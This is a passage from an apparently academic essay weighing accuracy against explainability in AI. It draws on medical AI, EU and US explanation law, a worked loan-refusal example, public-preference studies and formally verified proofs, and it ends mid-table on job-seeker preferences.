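Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's claim that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to offset the risks. They reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be lethal, because it leaves out how doctors use the outputs.

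One danger is algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting a system's advice even after seeing that it performs well. It is most common when people are experts, have seen the system make a mistake, or find the system opaque. A hospital's senior doctors may meet all three conditions. If they ignore an excellent system but use a slightly worse one they understand, patients will do better with the worse one. Hatherley and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason to build interpretable systems even if the doctors' preference is a prejudice.

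Doctors may also want different things from the same system. In a study of pathologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. For the second group, understanding why the system picked an area could matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

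Patients may care less than doctors about interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. But sometimes an explanation affects whether people accept a decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions about whether further treatment would be pointless. Disputes over these decisions often arise because doctors haven't been open about what they expect or why they want to stop treatment. A more accurate prediction that nobody can explain could therefore lead to more disputes, although its accuracy might compensate for its opacity.

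London's own proposal answers much of this criticism. Before hospitals adopt a system, he wants trials that compare it with standard care and measure results that matter to patients. These trials would show the effect of doctors ignoring the system or trusting it too much. Buijsman likewise accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable one. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since neither can support choosing an opaque model only because it scored higher on a test set.

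When Hatherley and colleagues were writing, there was little evidence that even very accurate medical AI had benefited patients, but there is more now. Buijsman describes a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a scan, the patient had further tests. This saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. The radiologist and the system worked separately, so the radiologist couldn't defer to the system or stubbornly reject its advice.

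Buijsman's other outcome-based argument is that transparency helps after a mistake. Patients who want to challenge a decision need to know the reasoning behind it, and developers can correct an error more precisely if they know its cause. Sometimes the cause is fairly obvious from the error itself, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light of similar shape and colour, but most mistakes are subtler. Buijsman admits, though, that hopes of precise fixes may be partly wishful thinking, since developers often can't do much beyond retraining the system on different data. For language models, then, the argument supports investing in interpretability research but isn't yet a good reason to accept a much less accurate model.

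### Reliability on open-ended tasks

Dose-AI has a clearly defined task, so its developers can test it on patients with the relevant cancers and compare its doses with those that specialists consider right. A general-purpose language model has no such fixed test population, because a doctor might ask it to interpret a rash and later to draft a letter to an insurer.

Grote and Buchholz note that nobody can guarantee in advance that a machine learning model's output is correct. Any guarantee depends on conditions, such as having enough data that represent the setting where people will use the model. A single accuracy figure for an assistant therefore depends on the mix of questions. If a model has accuracy $a_i$ on questions of type i, and these make up a share $w_i$ of all questions, its overall accuracy is

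$$A = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Suppose an assistant is right about common drugs 98% of the time and about rare drugs 70% of the time. If 90% of the test questions concern common drugs, it scores 95.2%. On a specialist ward where half the questions concern rare drugs, it would be right only 84% of the time. Accuracy can vary between settings even for a system with a narrower purpose. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

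Rare and serious errors are harder still to rule out. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in n independent tests, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that dangerous mistakes occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000, a hospital would need to test about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous mistakes. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model, and the results would apply only to questions like those tested.

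Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a correct answer. Two good letters to an insurer can differ in every sentence. Predictions can also change what happens. If a model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate and nurses prevent the decline, the prediction will look wrong in the records even though it was useful.

The indicators that Durán and Jongsma use can still help, but they support narrower claims. The hospital could settle on one version of the summariser, test it on a random sample of its own records and continue to check samples after adopting it. That would provide decent evidence of the model's reliability for discharge summaries at that hospital, but little evidence of how well it answers questions about drug interactions.

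London's rule is therefore stricter than it first seems. If people are likely to use a system in a way nobody has validated, he would discourage that use. Applied consistently, the rule covers much of what people do with general-purpose assistants, since they constantly ask new kinds of questions and rarely learn whether the answers were right. His argument can justify a hospital's use of an opaque summariser, but it can't justify giving doctors the same model as an all-purpose adviser just because it did well on a medical exam.

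Understanding a model could help in situations that tests don't cover. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem when it undermines generalisation to new settings or the way doctors and machines make decisions together. If engineers knew that a summariser found medications by looking for a heading used in one hospital's records, they could predict that it would fail elsewhere. Current methods can sometimes provide such clues about a language model, but nobody can use them to certify that it will work in every new setting.

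### Is there a double standard?

The last defence of opaque systems is that people are opaque too. According to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton uses the example of a handwritten digit to illustrate that both people and neural networks interpret what they see without being able to explain how. London makes a similar point about experienced doctors, who often adapt a treatment to a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that go beyond the published evidence. Other doctors may have no way of knowing what these judgements are based on.

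John Zerilli and colleagues call it a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Zerilli's group points out that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Durán and Jongsma use this argument to defend holding doctors responsible for decisions they make with opaque systems. Doctors already use MRI scanners without fully understanding how the machines work, and are still responsible for using them properly.

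Buijsman replies that a human explanation can be useful even if it isn't a perfect record of the person's thinking, because colleagues can still judge whether the reasons are good. If a surgeon says she operated because a scan showed a blockage, another surgeon can look at the scan. Buijsman suspects that people make the effort to explain high-stakes decisions to one another because doing so leads to better decisions.

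This reply doesn't clearly favour people over current language models, which can also give reasons. A model that recommends surgery can cite the blockage, and a surgeon can check the scan for it, as they would for a colleague. Hinton described a machine that couldn't explain itself, but a modern assistant will explain almost anything when asked. Its explanation may not reflect how it actually reached its answer, but the same is true of a person's. If colleagues only need reasons they can check, some opaque models already meet the standard applied to people.

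There are still good reasons to treat people and models differently. Hospitals have much more experience with how doctors make mistakes than with how a new model does. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect patients in thousands of hospitals at once, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. But models are easier to test. Engineers can run a model on the same record a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which nobody could do with a doctor. It makes sense to demand more testing of a model than of a person, because more testing is possible and more people are at risk. An opaque model can meet this demand, since testing a model doesn't require it to be interpretable.

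## What people affected by a decision are owed

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model called IMPACT to score its teachers and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. More testing might have shown that the scores were accurate, but a dismissed teacher still wouldn't have known what she had done wrong or what to do differently at her next school.

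In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Vredenburgh uses this case to argue that people in the teachers' position have a right to an explanation. Her argument doesn't depend on explanations improving outcomes, unlike the argument that they help staff catch mistakes. The philosophers Bram Vaassen and Seth Lazar reach similar conclusions from different starting points. These differences affect who should get an explanation, when, and what it has to contain.

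### Acting for oneself

Vredenburgh starts with institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare agencies and many employers. These people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, working out how to meet them, and challenging mistakes. They can't do any of this well without knowing the rules and the reasons for them. She concludes that decision-makers owe them this information if they can provide it without too great a burden.

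Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence of wrongdoing. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for every one. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence wouldn't have known what to do with it. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score needs to know the reason for that rule to dispute it. Otherwise, she may not realise that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure.

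The explanation can be fairly general. Australia's Robodebt system looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging puts her income at $1,000 in every fortnight, so the system would bill her for benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the software had processed their own case.

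Simple explanations of a decision may be wrong, and accurate ones may be too complicated to use. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to give this kind of help. After the state automated its system, people received notices reading "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

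Cordasco and Véliz raise a more serious objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Sometimes nobody can set the criteria for a decision in advance, as when a panel looks for the most original of 50 research proposals. In such cases, they argue, requiring explanations that are both true and independently checkable makes decisions less accurate, whether a person or an AI system decides. A general right to explanation would then harm some of the people it is meant to protect. They conclude that self-advocacy can't justify such a right by itself, though legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular cases.

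The objection is weaker for loans, because a lender can at least say what it is trying to predict and which facts it considers. But it still applies, since a lender allowed to use only patterns it can explain might have to ignore some that predict repayment.

Vredenburgh asks for an explanation of the decision, not of the model's internal computation. This can be hard with a language model, because the model may follow no rule that anybody wrote. She suggests fitting a simpler program to the model's outputs and describing that instead, but Rudin's objection applies again, since the simpler program may be wrong about the person who is asking. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can get the kind of explanation people want from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes.

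### Planning a life

Vredenburgh's teachers needed reasons after a decision, but Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, is more concerned with people who haven't applied for anything yet. He imagines GOV-1, an AI system that chooses government employees from their answers to a questionnaire. It is fair, people trust it, no other method picks better candidates, and applicants who disagree with its decision can have their case reconsidered. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad.

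Vaassen argues that people are autonomous only if they can shape their lives by planning, and that they can't plan for a life-changing decision without knowing what influences it. GOV-1 therefore makes them less autonomous even if it never picks the wrong candidate.

What they need to know, on his account, is causal. A factor X helps to explain an outcome Y if changing X, while leaving the other causes alone, changes Y or its probability. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, there must be two values a and b for which

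$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=a)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=b))$$

where "do" means that someone sets X to that value instead of just observing it. Many such patterns aren't worth reporting. If leaving numbers out of a Twitter handle improved the chances of one narrow group of applicants by 0.02%, nobody could plan a career around it. If applicants almost always need a degree, they should know that before they turn 18.

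Researchers can find out which answers affect a model's decisions without access to its internals. They can change one answer at a time on many questionnaires, record the results and publish the patterns that hold across most applicants. They have to do this before people apply, because an explanation of one refusal comes too late for somebody who has spent four years on the wrong degree.

Publishing the patterns could make them less predictive. If students learn that debate-club members do well with GOV-1, they may join debate clubs without learning to debate, and membership will become a worse sign of ability. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes the result the institution wants, rather than which signs it uses. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt to impress a lender also becomes less risky.

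Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, makes a deeper criticism of this kind of advice in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*. Some American authorities use algorithms to estimate whether a child is at risk at home. Suppose such an algorithm told parents they could keep their child if they stopped drinking, started mental health treatment or moved house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

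Vaassen wants people to have several realistic options, which would reduce the pressure. But having those options wouldn't let the parents question whether moving house makes their child any safer. For that, they need the kind of reasons Vredenburgh demands.

### Using power legitimately

Pamuk would have governments justify whole systems to the public instead of advising individuals one at a time. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also puts the public first. He argues that governments and companies increasingly use AI to govern, which includes setting and enforcing rules for other people. Good results alone don't justify such power, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the authorisation of the people they govern. People can't authorise or limit power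 they can't check, so those in power must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to find out whether they meet these conditions.

To show why secrecy matters, Lazar imagines a town that chooses 100 residents at random to fine people for littering, but tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. One of the 100 orders a passer-by to pick up a can. Nobody can confirm that she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any.

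On this view, officials need to be able to explain their decisions, and the system as a whole, if the public asks, but they needn't explain every decision to the person it affects. Where openness would help an enemy or let people cheat, they can give their explanations privately to elected representatives.

Lazar answers the medical argument for putting accuracy first by saying that medicine has three features often missing elsewhere: trials can measure how well a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A court that detains a defendant never learns what he would have done if released, so nobody can fully test a system that advised the judge to detain him. This is a good reply for courts, but in making it Lazar concedes much of the argument about medicine.

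It is also unclear how far Lazar's argument applies to banks. A borrower who can try five other lenders isn't governed by the one that refused her. But if all six use the same scoring model, the company that built it has more of the kind of power Lazar describes.

Lazar says the public needs to know which rules an institution applied, what data it used, who was responsible, whether it treated similar people alike, and whether a trivial change to the input would have reversed the result. An institution can answer most of these questions with documentation and tests, and Lazar says the public doesn't need a technical account of how a model works. But he also wants systems to reach decisions for the right reasons, and for a language model that comes close to requiring interpretability.

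### When a person makes the decision

Buijsman accepts the case for explanations but doesn't think it rules out opaque AI. In his view, someone must be able to explain the final decision, and people can often do this if the AI system has the right role.

In one of his examples, an AI system suggests conditions a patient might have and tests that would help tell them apart, but it does not decide whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. In another, a health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. Everyone whose claim is rejected can therefore talk to a person who knows why.

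Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 loan applications, and an officer has to confirm each refusal. If she spends 90 seconds on each, she needs seven and a half hours. She can't read a 60-page file in 90 seconds, so any reason she gives will come from the model or from a guess about the model. Buijsman rejects arrangements like this, in which people only check outputs. If she spent half an hour on each file and decided without seeing the model's score, she could give her own reasons, but the 300 files would take 150 hours.

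A bank could test how much its officers rely on the model's score by hiding the score in a random sample of files. If, among applicants the model would refuse, officers refuse 98% when they see the score and only 75% when they don't, the score strongly influences their decisions.

Buijsman's proposal has two weak points. He says nobody needs to contest an approved insurance claim, which is plausible for insurance but less so for credit, because a borrower can suffer badly from a loan she can't repay. The proposal also assumes that the person explaining the decision has seen the relevant evidence. A doctor can explain a diagnosis well without knowing about a test that the system never suggested, and a loan officer who works from a summary can give honest reasons for refusing a loan without knowing about a document that the summary left out.

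### How the law makes the duty specific

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, infeasible or poorly targeted. Existing law mostly gives particular people a right to particular information instead, and a court or regulator can check whether they received it.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer, without meaningful human involvement, makes a decision that seriously affects them. Taylor notes that this phrase has caused legal controversy. When Vaassen was writing, some scholars thought the law gave no right to an explanation of an individual decision, and that even slight human involvement could free a company from the duty to provide this information.

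The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of this. In 2023 it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. On 27 February 2025 it decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the customer failed Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check.

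The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The court added that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This resembles the causal information that Vaassen wants, although people get it only after a decision.

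Companies can't avoid the duty to explain just by calling the information a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also bars national laws from automatically denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

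The AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which, according to the European Commission, include credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions covering details including its accuracy and limitations. The article gives the loan applicant nothing directly. Vaassen criticised an early draft of the Act for this omission, and the final version includes Article 86, which lets people ask the organisation that made a decision about them to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

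Lenders don't have to comply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so someone refused a loan probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

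American credit law has for decades required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and it makes no exception for complex models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her. It must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender needn't explain why they counted against her.

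The official commentary on Regulation B even describes how to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor. For each factor i, the lender can calculate

$$g_i = \bar{s}_i - s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the applicant's points and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for payment history, where those people averaged 17, and 14 for stable income, where they averaged 16. The gaps are 12 and 2, so payment history is the main reason. A language model that produces a single score has no points to compare, so the lender needs another method.

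### One refused loan

Suppose a self-employed translator applies for a loan and uploads 60 pages of documents. A language model summarises them and scores the application at 56 out of 100, and the bank requires 60. An officer reads the summary, spends 90 seconds on the file and confirms the refusal. The model's output lists "irregular monthly income" as the reason.

To check that reason, the bank's engineers change one thing at a time and score each version 20 times, because the score varies from run to run.

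| Version of the application | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 56 |
| Same yearly income, paid evenly each month | 57 |
| Missed card payment removed | 67 |
| Missed payment left in, with the card company's letter added to the summary | 66 |

In the letter, the card company admits that the missed payment was its own mistake. The translator had included the letter in her application, but the model left it out of the summary.

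If individual scores have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the difference between two of these averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{20}+\frac{4^2}{20}} \approx 1.3$$

The one-point change from evening out her income could easily be chance, but the 10- and 11-point changes almost certainly aren't. The missed payment was therefore a main reason for the refusal, and irregular income apparently wasn't. The repeated runs also show that the result was partly luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of runs on the original application would have reached 60. That should worry anyone who shares Lazar's concern about decisions that trivial changes can reverse.

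Each rule would require something different from the bank or its supplier:

| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | What would satisfy it here |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Lender to applicant | "A missed card payment", given as a specific reason |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Whoever makes the automated decision, to the applicant | Which of her data counted and how; for example, that she would have scored about 67 without the missed payment |
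| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to bank | How to interpret the score, how much it varies, and how often summaries leave out documents |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Bank to applicant | That a model summarised and scored her file, that the officer relied on the score, and that the missed payment was a main element |

The GDPR row assumes that the officer's 90 seconds don't count as meaningful human involvement. The bank might dispute that, but after the SCHUFA ruling it would struggle to win the argument if its officers nearly always follow the score. The Article 13 duty may also fall on the bank, because under the AI Act an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer can take on the developer's duties, even if another company trained the model.

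None of these rules requires anyone to explain the model's internal computation, and the engineers found the reason without doing so. But the minimum under Regulation B might not help the translator much. If the bank cites only "a missed card payment," she will know which fact to dispute and could send the letter again, but she won't know that the bank already had it. The GDPR and Article 86 explanations are more likely to reveal this because they concern how the bank used her information, though neither rule clearly requires the bank to mention a document that the model overlooked.

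She might also want to know why one missed payment should matter so much. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) notes that current methods mostly describe how a system works, and calls for people in her position to receive justifications as well. Vredenburgh would require the bank to state its rule on missed payments and defend it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*, including what data went into a decision and whom to contact for a human review. That contact may be the most useful to the translator, since anyone who reads the whole file will find the letter.

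### Whether the model's own reasons would do

The bank could have saved its engineers work by copying "irregular monthly income" into the refusal letter. That reason would have been specific and readable, but wrong. A US lender that sent it would have broken Regulation B, which requires the principal reasons given to be the ones that actually counted. The letter wouldn't satisfy the GDPR either, since the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. It would also have harmed the translator, who might have spent a year evening out her income to gain a single point.

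A longer chain of thought wouldn't solve this, because written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. The bank can treat the model's stated reason as a guess and test it by changing the application, as the engineers did. If the score changes as the reason implies it should, the bank has evidence that it can show a regulator. Testing every refusal this way would take many extra runs of the model, but the bank can automate them and has 30 days. The tests can miss a cause that nobody thought to vary. The engineers found the missing letter only because someone compared the summary with the file.

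A different design would avoid much of the problem. The language model could extract facts from the documents, such as income, debts and missed payments, with a page reference for each. A published scorecard could then calculate the score. The principal reasons would come directly from the points on the scorecard, and the translator could check every extracted fact against her own documents. The model might still overlook the letter, but she would see "missed payment, page 41" with no mention of the card company's admission on page 42, and could tell the bank what it had missed. The bank might lose some accuracy because the scorecard would leave out anything else the model had found in the 60 pages. It could measure that loss by scoring past applications both ways and comparing the scores with repayment records, though only for people it had lent to.

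## How the right priority changes with the use

The translator needed to know why the bank had refused her loan, but a patient with a suspected stroke may care much more that the diagnosis is right. Several research teams have made people choose between accuracy and explanation, and the answers depend on the use and on how the researchers asked the question.

### Two citizens' juries

The most careful of these studies is *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021). They ran two citizens' juries in 2019, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, roughly representative of England, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI.

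For each use, the jurors voted on three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could find out which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and came with no explanation. These are the votes of all 36 jurors:

| Use | System A (full explanation) | System B (partial explanation) | System C (most accurate) |
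|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who chose System C for strokes thought it would save lives, and saw little need for an explanation because doctors don't usually give one for this diagnosis. For kidney transplants, they thought patients mainly needed to know that they had a match. One group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That comparison leaves out the patients who didn't get the kidney, who might well want to know why.

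Jurors doubted that a vacancy has one best candidate, so they saw less value in a more accurate recruitment system. Feedback, however, could help rejected applicants do better next time. In the criminal justice case, jurors who wanted explanations thought these could show offenders what to change and help people notice biased data. Those who favoured System C hoped it would protect the public better or remove the bias of individual officers.

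According to HERC's project summary, *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, most jurors concluded that organisations needn't explain automated decisions where people wouldn't usually explain human ones. Their conclusion is a fair guide to what the public will tolerate, but it treats current practice as the standard, and that practice may be too secretive.

The medical and non-medical votes aren't perfectly comparable. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the other cases had recruiters and criminal justice experts instead of applicants and offenders. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, not to match real systems.

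### Larger experiments

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. Participants rated it important that an accurate AI system be explainable, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

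In two of the studies, people had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite properties. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce. These were the same conditions in which people had rated explanations most important.

The overall lean toward accuracy was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers probably fell on the other side. Stakes and scarcity had tiny effects. In the larger of the two studies, with 1,344 people, high stakes moved the average by 0.06 standard deviations and scarcity by 0.03. The slider may also have favoured accuracy, because its other end described an AI that was "not at all accurate", which would be useless however well people understood it.

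In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to imagine choosing a system for an organisation from more realistic options. The systems offered 75% accuracy with full transparency, 85% with partial transparency or 95% with none, and participants divided almost evenly among the three.

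People choosing a system for medicine favoured accuracy more than those choosing one for hiring, lending or criminal justice. In the researchers' statistical model, about 41% of people would pick the most accurate system to diagnose an eye disease and 27% would pick it to screen job applicants, if they saw error rates and didn't have to justify their choice. But the use and the other conditions the researchers varied together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, and most of the variation was among people in the same situation.

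A differently worded question produces nearly the opposite result. In a survey of UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 62% thought an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, and 8% thought accuracy was more important. The question didn't specify a use or how many extra mistakes an explanation would cause. Results also conflict within medicine. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy.

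### What preferences can and can't establish

These studies are good evidence of what people will accept, and the jurors gave some reasons that specialists might overlook. Preferences also matter morally when people choose risks for themselves. If a patient understands both options and prefers the opaque, more accurate system, her preference is a strong reason to let her use it.

But a majority can't give up someone else's claim to reasons. Even if all 36 jurors had voted for System C in the criminal justice case, an offender refused rehabilitation could still object that he had no way to contest the decision. The votes also aren't evidence that an accurate system has to be opaque, because the researchers built that assumption into the choice. And people can want the wrong thing. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) analyses people's choices between chatbots'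 replies and estimates that 16% of users gave no weight to the replies' accuracy ratings, but that doesn't justify giving those users false answers.

The trade-off studies all described hypothetical systems, most of which made a single kind of prediction with a known accuracy. A general-purpose language model has no single known accuracy, and its users may want a different kind of help. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that sources, explanations and confidence ratings were the features people valued most consistently in generative AI, at both low and high stakes. When the stakes were low, 72% of ordinary users chose sources, which let them check an answer without knowing how the model produced it.

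### Four features of a use

Accuracy and explanation matter to different degrees depending on whether people can check the output itself, whether they can undo errors, whether someone has a claim to reasons, and whether the model could cause serious harm that tests would miss. Here is how four uses compare:

| Use | Can people check the output itself? | Can they undo errors? | Does someone have a claim to reasons? | Could tests miss serious harm? |
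|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Almost completely | Yes | Not about the model | Very unlikely |
| Medical advice | Sometimes | Often not | Yes, especially if the patient has a choice to make | Yes, in rare cases |
| Hiring | Rarely | Rarely for the applicant | Yes | Yes, such as bias against a small group |
| Agent with wide permissions | Only in part | Often not | Sometimes, including outsiders | Yes |

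Noticing an error is much more useful if people can still do something about it. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases, people notice a share c of the errors, and they can undo a share r of the damage from each error they notice. The damage that remains, measured in uncorrected errors per case, is

$$e\,(1 - c\,r)$$

Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 4% of cases and people notice 20% of its errors, while an explainable model is wrong in 5% of cases and people notice 60%. If people can undo all the damage from the errors they notice, the explainable model is better, because the remaining damage is equivalent to uncorrected errors in 2.0% of cases, against 3.2% for the opaque model. If they can undo only a tenth of that damage, the opaque model is better (3.9% against 4.7%). When a decision is irreversible, an explanation prevents damage mainly if it arrives early enough for someone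 to stop the decision.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can ignore how a proof's author works. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its creator, de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that the language relies on a small trusted core and that others can check exported proofs independently. A proof that passes is equally correct whether a professor or an opaque model wrote it.

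Someone still has to read the statement the computer proved and check that it is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version about all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of the easy one.

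In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. For the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines.

OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two proofs don't correspond. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the written one may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

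Mathematicians want understanding as well as correct results. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. A readable proof is worth the effort if people want to learn from it. To establish correctness, the most useful step is to document the proof with a formal statement that experts have read and code that anyone can run. Interpretability and data disclosure would add nothing to the proof's correctness.

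### Medical advice

London's argument for putting accuracy first fits stroke diagnosis well, because delay is dangerous and trials can measure whether patients recover. It fits less well when the right treatment depends on what the patient values. Suppose a blood thinner would lower a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% but raise her risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. Whether she should take it depends partly on how she weighs those risks, which no test set records. She needs the figures and the evidence for them, and her doctor can check both even if nobody can follow the model's computation.

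For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points. Learning that the training data represented the US population added 11.9 points, compared with hearing nothing about the data. The researchers didn't test explanations, but their results suggest that patients value some disclosure about training data even when they care most about performance.

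For medical advice, the most useful form of transparency is documentation of tests on similar patients. Sources for each claim and a description of whom the training data represent also help, and none of these requires a less accurate model. A hospital should accept lower accuracy in return for interpretability only if there is good evidence that patients do better as a result.

### Hiring

Employers can't easily check whether a rejection was right, because they never learn how the rejected applicant would have done the job. The applicant usually gets no second chance at the vacancy, and she has a claim to an explanation even where the law doesn't require one.

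Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. These changes made people more likely to choose a system:

| Change | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
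| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

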